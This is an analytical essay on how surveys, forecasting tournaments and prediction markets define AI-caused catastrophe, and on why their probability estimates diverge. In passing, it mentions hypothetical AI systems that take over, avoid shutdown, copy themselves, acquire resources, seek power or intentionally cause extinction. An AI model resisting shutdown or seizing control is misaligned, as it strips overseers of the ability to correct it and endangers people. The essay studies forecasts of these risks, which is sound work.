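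A real tracking system passes the but-for test, because without it there would have been no fear and no war. For the bluff, the answer depends on what the baseline removes. In a world with no AI at all, nobody would have believed the claim, so AI in general was necessary for the war. Removing only the tracking system changes nothing, because it never existed. Correcting the rival's belief would also have prevented the war, even with every real AI system left in place. Similarly, weapons of mass destruction were among the stated reasons for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but few people would say that the weapons caused the war, since Iraq had no stockpiles of them.

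*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes states sabotaging rivals' AI projects for fear that one state will gain dominance. Such sabotage could lead to war in a few steps. One state's project appears close to a decisive lead. Its rival concludes that waiting would mean permanent defeat, and damages the project's computers with a cyberattack. The first state repairs them and moves the work to a better-protected site. The rival, now short of time, bombs the site and kills several hundred engineers. The first state retaliates against the rival's air bases, and the conflict spreads.

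No AI system has attacked anyone, and the people who ordered the bombing meant to destroy a building, not to start a war that would kill millions. As with the data centres in the 2040 war, AI is not a cause under a strict reading of proximate cause, but it is under the but-for test, unless the two states would soon have fought over something else. Even then, AI is a cause under the NESS test if the leaders attacked partly because of the rival's project.

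The published classifications give less consistent answers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural category covers both scenarios. Shah and colleagues' structural category excludes harm that a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented, and one president might have prevented this war by refusing to order the bombing. One could reply that any president in that position would have faced the same pressure, so replacing one would only have delayed the attack. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks by widespread use across society, which hardly describes a secret project at a single site.

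A minor detail could change the category. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the first attack would count as misuse if the saboteurs wrote their malicious code with a commercial AI model against its developer's wishes, but not if they wrote it by hand. The rival's fear, the bombing and the number of deaths could be the same in both cases.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present the threat of sabotage mainly as a deterrent. If it works, states will avoid reckless bids for dominance because they expect others to sabotage those bids, and this will prevent some catastrophes. An estimate of the net effect would have to weigh the catastrophes prevented against the wars that such threats might start.

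## Surveys of researchers and the wording of the question

Most surveys about AI risk ask for a percentage in a single sentence, without listing threat models, so respondents decide for themselves whether a war over AI or a slow loss of influence counts. Small changes to that sentence can therefore change which routes to catastrophe they include. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to different people.

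### Three versions of one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The organisers wrote to everyone whose address they could find, did not mention risk in the invitation and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% of those invited replied.

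The survey software randomly assigned each respondent only one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version asked about "future AI advances causing" this outcome. The loss-of-control version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it. The 100-year version added a deadline to the general wording. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, gives the share of high answers to each question.

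| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The text of both papers describes the last column as "greater than 10%", but a chart in the earlier paper labels it "10% or higher". Only the chart's label fits a median of 10%. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

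Adding a 100-year deadline to the question lowered the mean answer slightly. The direction of the change makes sense, because an event cannot be more likely to happen within 100 years than to happen at all. The small size of the drop suggests that researchers who expect a catastrophe mostly expect it within a century.

Researchers asked about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI gave higher figures than those asked about one caused by AI advances in general. On the face of it, their figures should have been no higher, because any catastrophe caused by that inability is also caused by AI advances. The general wording could also cover misuse, wars over AI, and AI advice that leads a cabinet to go to war, none of which would count under the narrower wording. In the thousand imagined futures, leaving out those routes cut the risk from 5% to 1%.

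### Why the narrower event got the higher number

Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the more worried researchers happened to get the loss-of-control question. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. A smaller survey in 2022 used the same two wordings and got the same medians, 5% and 10%, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. The 2022 gap is in the same direction but could be due to chance, because only about 150 people answered each version.

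The medians look so far apart because people answered in round numbers. At least half of those who got the general version answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, so at most 3% answered anything in between. If another three or four in every hundred had written 10 instead of 5, the median would have doubled to 10%. The gap between the medians therefore doesn't show that researchers think loss of control is twice as likely as AI catastrophe in general.

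Most of the gap between the means comes from higher answers, not rounding. Moving four people in a hundred from 5% to 10% raises the mean by only 0.2 points. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 points for the general version and 29 for the loss-of-control version, so the top quarter of answers began at 24% or lower for the general version and at 29% or higher for the loss-of-control version.

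That leaves the wording of the question. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a deadly flood than to an equally deadly flood from any cause anywhere in North America. A specific story is easier to imagine, and people tend to mistake that ease for likelihood. The phrase "human inability to control" gives readers a route to extinction, while "future AI advances" leaves them to think of one.

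Some respondents may also have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated how likely extinction would then be, which would make their higher number reasonable. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that people lose control of AI and a 50% chance that this would end in catastrophe. The answer to the question as written is 10%, but on the other reading it is 50%. If 8% of respondents raised their answers by this much because they misread the question, that would account for the whole gap between the means.

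Other respondents may have applied "AI advances causing" only to harm that the technology does without an intervening human failure. If people lost control of AI through carelessness, these respondents would blame the people, much as Hart and Honoré treat a voluntary human act as breaking the causal chain. On that reading, the narrower event is not part of the general one, which resolves the puzzle.

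The survey contains a bigger inconsistency that has had less attention. Nearly every respondent also answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question told them to assume that such machines would be built and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Because this category should include almost everything in the general version, and the question assumes the technology will exist, its mean should be at least as high as the general version's 16.2%, but it is little more than half that. A likely reason is that people assign less probability to the worst outcome when they must also assign some to four others, two of which are good.

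The experiment can show that wording changed the answers, but not which explanation is right, because each person gave only one number for one version of the question. A follow-up could ask one group for the chance that people lose control of AI, and then the chance that this leads to catastrophe. Another group could divide their general estimate among loss of control, misuse, war and other routes. If the puzzle came from misreading, it should mostly disappear in both groups.

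This inconsistency matters because the survey's organisers rely on the rule that respondents seem to have broken, which is that a general outcome is at least as likely as any narrower version of it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads it, reasons that if the median researcher sees a 5% chance within 100 years, then the chance for all time is presumably at least 5%. This supports her cautious claim that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. But the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control version gives at least 10%, and researchers who were asked the general question did not put the risk that high.

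Grace and her colleagues acknowledge such problems. Their respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The 5% median is more robust than many critics assume. AI Impacts found the same median among researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so it doesn't come from a worried minority who were keen to take part.

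AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a comment under *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that the results should be out soon, and the FAQ still lists them as coming. The latest published answers in the series are therefore from October 2023.

### Surveys that name a different cause

In his 2021 survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger asked researchers who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In one question the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the other it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%. The same 44 people answered both questions, so differences between groups do not explain the gap.

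This gap is easy to defend, because a researcher may think some systems would go against their deployers' wishes no matter how much research had been done, or that companies in a hurry would ignore the research. Neither number covers all the effects AI could have on the future. For example, if a dictator's AI does exactly what he wants, the result may be terrible, but it doesn't count as AI failing to do what its deployer wanted.

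Both medians are far above 5%, but Bensinger's respondents had chosen to work on the problem, and a future can lose most of its value without anyone dying. A commenter on his post noted that three earlier anonymous surveys produced notably lower figures for somewhat similar questions.

In another 2021 survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the explanation. The scenarios included a superintelligent system, deliberate misuse and, under a but-for test, a war that would not have ended in catastrophe without developments in AI. Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, so two of them could report the same total risk while worrying about quite different events.

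A 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues summarise, covered only catastrophes caused by the decisions of AI or machine learning systems, a much narrower cause. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed that such decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That wording would probably exclude an attack by terrorists who used AI to design a virus, since the terrorists would decide to release it. The result is also hard to compare with a median probability, because someone could call an event plausible whether they thought its probability was 1% or 50%.

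In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, 59 respondents agreed to share their answers. Their median probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. One respondent attributed most of their probability to effects such as nuclear war. If this person meant wars that AI helps to bring about, they would give a much lower probability when asked about inability to control AI, even though their view of the future would be the same. The median doesn't show how many other respondents counted such wars.

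*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives separate estimates for 24 risks instead of a single total. 272 experts rated the risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of them. These figures are high partly because of the threshold for a catastrophe, which is, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single bad hurricane can cause financial losses that large.

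Those 18 probabilities add up to more than 180% because more than one of the catastrophes could happen and because a single large cyberattack could count under several of the risks, like the wars that belonged under both AI and war.

### The greatest worry

One UK survey appears to contradict all of these. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risks. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

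The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% from the 2023 survey is the median researcher's probability. If a hundred researchers all saw a 10% chance of extinction and a 95% chance that AI would flood elections with false information, they might all name false information as their greatest worry. The share for existential risk would then be zero. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at one in a thousand might still worry about it most, because nothing else would be as bad.

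In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 86% of researchers thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Under the general wording, 47% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment, so roughly a third or more must hold both views. An open question about worries is still useful because it shows what people think of unprompted. AI Impacts, which runs the competing survey, puts the UCL team's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own.

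Two surveys from autumn 2026 also measure attitudes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed think the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe meets or exceeds what they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Experts who would tolerate a 0.1% risk and experts who would tolerate a 10% risk could both give that answer. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They could be worried about extinction, unemployment or something else.

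### Putting the question to the public

In March 2026, a public audience at Harvard answered a modified version of the general question before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 in the room, who completed the survey both times. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

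Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes the answer a conditional probability. A respondent might think catastrophe is 60% likely if governments leave AI companies alone and 10% likely if they step in, and consider the two scenarios equally likely. That respondent should answer 60% to Kestin and Soares's question and 35% to the researchers' question, which sets no such condition.

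The audience also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and Kestin and Soares counted each choice as the midpoint of its range. An answer of 5%, the researchers' median, would have fallen in the range from 5% to 20% and counted as 12.5%. Ranges also make the median move in large steps. It rose by 20 points, although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times and the mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

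Kestin and Soares acknowledge these differences, but the audience probably matters more than any of them. These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, so the results are better evidence about persuasion than about public opinion. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

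A YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025 is a better guide to what the public thinks. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. The higher figure for loss of control makes sense here, because the pollsters didn't ask people to assume that losing control would end in catastrophe.

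### What "p(doom)" leaves out

People in the AI industry often summarize AI risk as one figure, p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but they don't agree on what doom is. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses it for the probability of extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but a footnote quotes Wikipedia's broader definition, which covers any existentially catastrophic outcome of AI. A permanent dictatorship that ruled through obedient AI would count only under the Wikipedia definition.

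Survey results lose their qualifications in the same way. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls headlines from January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean of 14.4% from the 100-year version of the question as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk", although it warns that definitions of doom vary. In both cases the researchers were estimating extinction or severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to each. Grace adds that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. The choice of average also matters, since the 655 people whose mean was 14.4% had a median of 5%.

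Such numbers became international news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, then wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade".

Hubinger's statement was more exact than most because it gave a definite outcome and a deadline, but others soon changed it. Shendruk quotes it correctly, then restates it a few lines later as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean only 4% to 5% by the end of 2030. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, has no deadline.

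Other researchers seemed to agree with Hubinger but described different events. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People could permanently lose control and survive, so this is not quite a warning about extinction.

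Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did mention extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* summarises his view as at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to it, with no date. "Lead to" is also looser than "kill". If states fought a war over AI and nobody survived, AI would have led to extinction, but few people would say AI had killed everyone. A table of p(doom) figures would list both men at 10% or more without showing how their claims differ.

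Shendruk objects that p(doom) has no data behind it and makes a guess sound scientific. Grace accepts that researchers' forecasts are rough, but argues that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than unstated ones. Even a rough guess is more useful with a stated outcome, cause and deadline, so formal forecasting questions set these out in advance.

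## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

In forecasting, resolution is a judge's decision about whether the answer to a question was yes or no, and points, prizes or money depend on it. If a question asks only whether AI will "cause" a billion deaths, forecasters have to guess how the judge would treat a war that began with bad AI advice. Careful question writers therefore specify the causal test, the amount of harm, the deadline and the judge in the fine print.

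### The one-year rule

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions about politics and economics, and the rest were experts on AI and other dangers. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

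To count as a catastrophe, an event had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. In the AI version of the extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause" such an outcome, so the answer depends on what "cause" means.

Under the fine print of the tournament's nuclear question, nuclear weapons cause deaths either directly or as a "proximate cause", which covers events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons within the previous year. As a rule of thumb, if the weapons could have failed without making the event much less likely, they did not cause it. Deaths in a nuclear winter count too. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, with the same threshold of 5,000 survivors, uses almost the same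 wording for AI, so the tournament's AI questions probably defined causation the same way.

"Proximate cause" here refers to the but-for test, not its usual legal meaning, and only the words "substantial" and "within one year" limit how remote a cause can be.

The imagined war of 2040 kills thirty million people, about 0.3% of humanity, which is far below the tournament's threshold however the war started. In a version that kills a billion, the cabinet reads the faulty AI summary and strikes within a week. That war would count as caused by AI if it would have been very unlikely without the summary, even though ministers made the decision.

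The rule of thumb about failure is hard to transfer from nuclear weapons to AI. A nuclear weapon that fails does nothing, but the AI system's failure, a faulty summary, started the war. The answer might also depend on whether the faulty system is compared with one that was switched off or one that read the satellite pictures correctly. A nervous cabinet with no summary might still have attacked, while a correct summary would have reassured it.

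Whether a war over AI counts depends on what "involvement" means. When one state bombs another's data centres, the AI inside them neither fights nor advises anyone, but it is the reason for the attack. If the AI had stopped working a month earlier and the attacker had known, there would probably have been no war. The war counts if "involvement" includes being a cause in this sense. It probably doesn't count if the feared AI system never existed, because then only a belief about AI was involved. For the nuclear question, a panel of experts settles such disputes.

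The one-year limit matters most for slow projects. Suppose a group uses an AI model to design a virus in January 2040, spends eighteen months learning to grow it, and releases it in July 2041. The epidemic would not have happened without the design, but the rule excludes it unless the group kept using AI in the laboratory. If 6 of the 15 misuse futures in the earlier example were excluded for this reason, the share of futures that count would fall from 5% to 4.4%, even though AI was as necessary in those 6 as in the other 9.

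The one-year limit works worse for cumulative harm. In the war that follows twenty years of decaying diplomacy, the foreign ministries still use AI in the final year, so its involvement is recent enough. But removing AI for that year alone might not prevent the war, because by then the officials have forgotten how to negotiate without it, and the AI use that did the damage is too old to count. A one-year limit suits nuclear weapons, whose part in a war is sudden and obvious, much better than a technology that people use every day for decades.

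### Why the rows do not add up

The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction from AI at 0.38%. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares them with the forecasts for other dangers. The table shows the superforecasters' medians for 2100 and their sum.

| Cause | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
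|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these rows | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

Whether AI or nuclear weapons ranks as the greater danger depends on how many deaths the definition requires. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. Several teams doubted that anything could leave so few people alive. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and another that an AI system trying to stay switched on would have little reason to see people in remote places as a threat.

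The rows should not be added together, partly because one disaster can belong to two of them. Some teams included nuclear war among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, for instance if armed forces planned strategy with AI they did not understand. Such a war would pass the but-for test for both AI and nuclear weapons. This overlap should make the sum of the rows larger than the total, as it did with the 25 wars in the imagined futures.

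Here the rows add up to less than the total, and for extinction they add up to less than half of it. One reason is that the median total need not equal the sum of the medians. Suppose three people put the risk from AI at 1%, 1% and 10%, and the risk from nuclear weapons at 1%, 10% and 1%. Both medians are 1%, but the three people's totals are 2%, 11% and 11%, so the median total is 11%. Forecasters may also have been thinking of dangers that have no row, such as climate change or a technology not yet invented. The difference between the total and the sum of the rows doesn't measure those dangers alone, because it also reflects overlap and the way medians combine.

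A survey after the tournament asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster said 1%. Hadshar compares this with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction caused by AI, and concludes that their estimate of AI risk more than quadrupled. But the new question didn't require AI to be the cause, and superforecasters in the tournament had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so some of the apparent increase may be risk from other causes.

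The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so for questions with deadlines after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Scores therefore depend partly on how other participants interpret the word "cause", regardless of what a judge might decide in 2100. The superforecasters in the top fifth by this measure gave lower probabilities for AI-caused catastrophe (1.82%) and extinction (0.088%). That might mean better forecasters worry less. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, which would help them predict one another's answers.

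### Splitting the forecast by cause

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why the two sides were so far apart. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project. For eight weeks the two sides read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

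The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Its definition was narrower than in most surveys of researchers because it excluded disempowerment. Humanity had to go extinct or suffer a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Permanent AI rule over a large and comfortable population would not qualify. One concerned participant lowered their forecast slightly after giving more weight to an AI takeover that left people alive, an outcome they put at 10%.

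AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. This is a but-for test without the one-year limit, so it would include the virus that took eighteen months to grow and a war over AI that ended in extinction. The comparison is with a world that has the AI of 2022, rather than a world without AI. Half of the panel would be staff working on global health and half staff working on long-run risks. Forecasters had to imagine the panel's verdict on an extinction, because no panel could meet after one.

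One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, interpreted causation broadly. Asked for the chance that AI would kill at least 60% of humanity within five years, he thought that a virus made with AI would probably count, and so would a nuclear war that followed a shift in power due to AI. He expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that he could hardly think of a large enough disaster, other than an asteroid strike, without "a major AI component". This moves from the but-for test towards mere involvement, because AI could be a major component of a disaster that would have happened without it. Yet Blake's forecast was only 1.5%, close to the sceptics' median of 1% and far below the concerned group's median of 32%. Since he interpreted causation so broadly, he must have thought a disaster of that size very unlikely from almost any cause.

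Median forecasts for existential catastrophe changed little over eight weeks of discussion, falling from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rising from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited policy responses to AI. One sceptic changed their forecast twice because of the definition. They raised it after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came later, then cut it from 0.3% to 0.2% after working out that an economy below $1 trillion implied the deaths of about 85% of humanity.

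Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A typical pair of opponents gave forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would narrow that gap by an average of only 1.2 points.

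At a participant's suggestion, everyone then gave separate probabilities for different outcomes. "Very low well-being" in the table means people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 at the time.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
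| People intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI, or people using it, more than halves the population | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of the above, as a separate question | 35% | 7.6% |

These answers allow comparisons that change one part of the definition at a time. The narrowest event is an AI system intentionally causing extinction by 2100. Adding unintentional extinction and misuse raises the concerned group's estimate from 12% to about 15.5% and the sceptics' from 0.02% to about 0.06%. Both totals are rough because they add medians, and the sum of medians need not equal the median of the sums. Including these causes roughly triples the sceptics' estimate but leaves it tiny, and the gap between the groups grows by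 about three percentage points.

Widening the definition of harm has a much larger effect. With all of these causes still included, also counting a halved population and very low well-being roughly doubles the concerned group's estimate, to 35%, and raises the sceptics' more than a hundredfold, to 7.6%. Extending the deadline from 2100 to a thousand years then raises the concerned group's estimate only to 40%, because most of its estimated risk comes before 2100, but roughly quadruples the sceptics', to 30%. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

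The definition of harm and the deadline therefore explain much more of the disagreement than the definition of cause does. But the definition of cause matters more to the sceptics' estimate once harm includes misery as well as death. Excluding deliberate misuse of AI, such as using it to run a global surveillance state, would cut their 7.6% by more than half, but would take only about 2.5 points off the concerned group's estimate.

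The categories have gaps, too. The misuse row for extinction covers only cases where people intend to cause it. A terrorist who used a virus to attack one city and accidentally killed everyone wouldn't fit, so the 0.5% and 0.03% probably understate the risk from misuse in its usual sense. A war over AI fought with ordinary weapons has no obvious row, although it would count under the main question if it led to extinction.

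The apparent agreement over a thousand years also depends on which medians are used. The 40% and 30% come from subtracting the medians for "none of these outcomes", 60% and 70%, from 100%, which leaves the groups ten points apart. The sceptics' medians for separate periods were 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the rest of the thousand years, which add up to 39.6%. The concerned group's medians for the same periods add up to 39%.

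The study's 22 participants were picked because they disagreed, so their answers cannot show how common either view is. The study also took place in spring 2023, and most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years. More thought could also reverse an answer. One question described two AI disasters before 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. After about ten minutes, the concerned group treated such disasters as one of the strongest signs of greater danger. After about an hour, the group's median participant thought the disasters would lower the risk of existential catastrophe. Individual estimates of the risk after two such disasters ranged from 6% to 90%.

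The organisers also had to clarify that question halfway through. In May 2023 they explained that AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without them, but that a terrorist's use of AI to build a much more dangerous biological weapon would. A few days later they added that "damage" did not include a fall in a company's market value.

### Orders, negligence and share prices

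Public forecasting sites have many questions about AI disasters, and the exact terms of those questions vary more than the tournament's. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts. On Manifold, people bet mostly with play money, and the market price serves as the probability. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage before 2032. They gave 25% for a malfunction that killed at least 1,000 people or did at least $200 billion of damage.

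Both questions require the AI system to behave unexpectedly. Harm that a person ordered doesn't count, and neither does harm caused by negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Excluding negligence could rule out many real accidents. In the 2018 Uber crash, engineers had switched off the emergency brake, so a judge could blame them and decide that no AI malfunction had occurred.

A similar Manifold question, also with a threshold of $1 billion, valued each death at $10 million, so 100 deaths were enough to meet it. The AI had to take part in the decisions that led to the disaster. If it only helped a person develop a weapon, the disaster did not count, even if that person could never have built the weapon without the AI. Such a disaster passes the but-for test and would count under the rule Rosenberg and colleagues used.

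Another Manifold question, which counted misuse and the use of AI in war, gave a 32% chance of a disaster before 2030 with at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage "directly attributable to AI". Traders gave a lower probability to an AI disaster that killed 100,000 people before 2029, even though it required fewer deaths. That question's rules excluded AI following an authorised person's orders. The prices don't show how much of the difference came from misuse, because the first question also covered an extra year and could resolve yes on economic damage alone.

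Counting economic damage can also make a question ambiguous. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model became famous in early 2025, technology companies lost roughly $1 trillion in market value. This was a mild case of human reaction, because the losses came from investors responding to the model and not from a malfunction or an attack, but a very literal judge could have called it an AI disaster. Most of the disaster questions excluded such losses, but two on Manifold did not do so explicitly. One of these, which stood at 44%, was about a disaster before 2070 that killed a million people or did $1 trillion of damage.

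Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) has forecasters estimate two probabilities. The first is the chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within five years at some point this century. The second is the chance that, if this happens, the cause will be an AI "failure-mode", meaning that the catastrophe results "principally" from the deployment of AI systems. This test is stricter than a but-for test, which would count any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. A war that AI advice set off might pass the but-for test, but a judge could still decide that it resulted principally from an old territorial dispute.

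In early 2025 the two answers were 33% and about 40%, which multiply to 13%. By March the second answer had fallen to 30%, which would lower the product to 10% if the first had not changed. Forecasters disagreed widely on the second question, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 10% to about 67%. Hadshar's earlier account of the tournament lists a Metaculus figure of 4% for the same event, so the estimate had at least doubled without any change in definition. Some of the difference between two forecasts comes from forecasters changing their minds, or from different people answering.

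### Forecasts that cannot all be right

In early 2025, Manifold traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000, so the first probability should not be higher than the second. The difference is only one percentage point, and each market had fewer than 15 traders.

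Two other markets, both on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, were further apart, at 13% and 5%. Markets with deadlines from 2060 to 2150 all stood between 12% and 13%. If the 13% for 2030 was right, the later markets implied almost no additional risk over the following 120 years.

Nobody can collect winnings if humanity goes extinct, so traders have a reason to bet against extinction whatever they believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the question that stood at 13%, tried to avoid this by having it close in 2027 and return the stakes, so that traders can profit only by predicting how the price will move. His question may also attract people who share his pessimism about AI.

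Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* contains a less obvious contradiction. It gives the chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 under several pairs of opposite conditions. The chance is 13% if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years until 2030, and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall chance must be between 5% and 13%. But the chance is 45% if somebody shuts down an AI system before 2050 because it seeks power, and 13% if nobody does, so the overall chance must also be between 13% and 45%. Both pairs can be right only if the overall chance is 13%, revenue is certain to keep doubling and no such shutdown ever happens. Hardly anyone had traded in this market, so nobody had corrected the contradiction.

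Metaculus had a similar problem on a larger scale. Under the one-year but-for rule, its forecasters gave AI a 2% chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors. On another question, forecasters put existential risk at 50% if the first general AI system appeared between 2025 and 2030, and they thought an arrival in that period was about as likely as not. Together, those answers imply a risk of around 25%. "Existential" covers more than near-extinction, which might explain some of the difference, and the two questions also attracted different forecasters.

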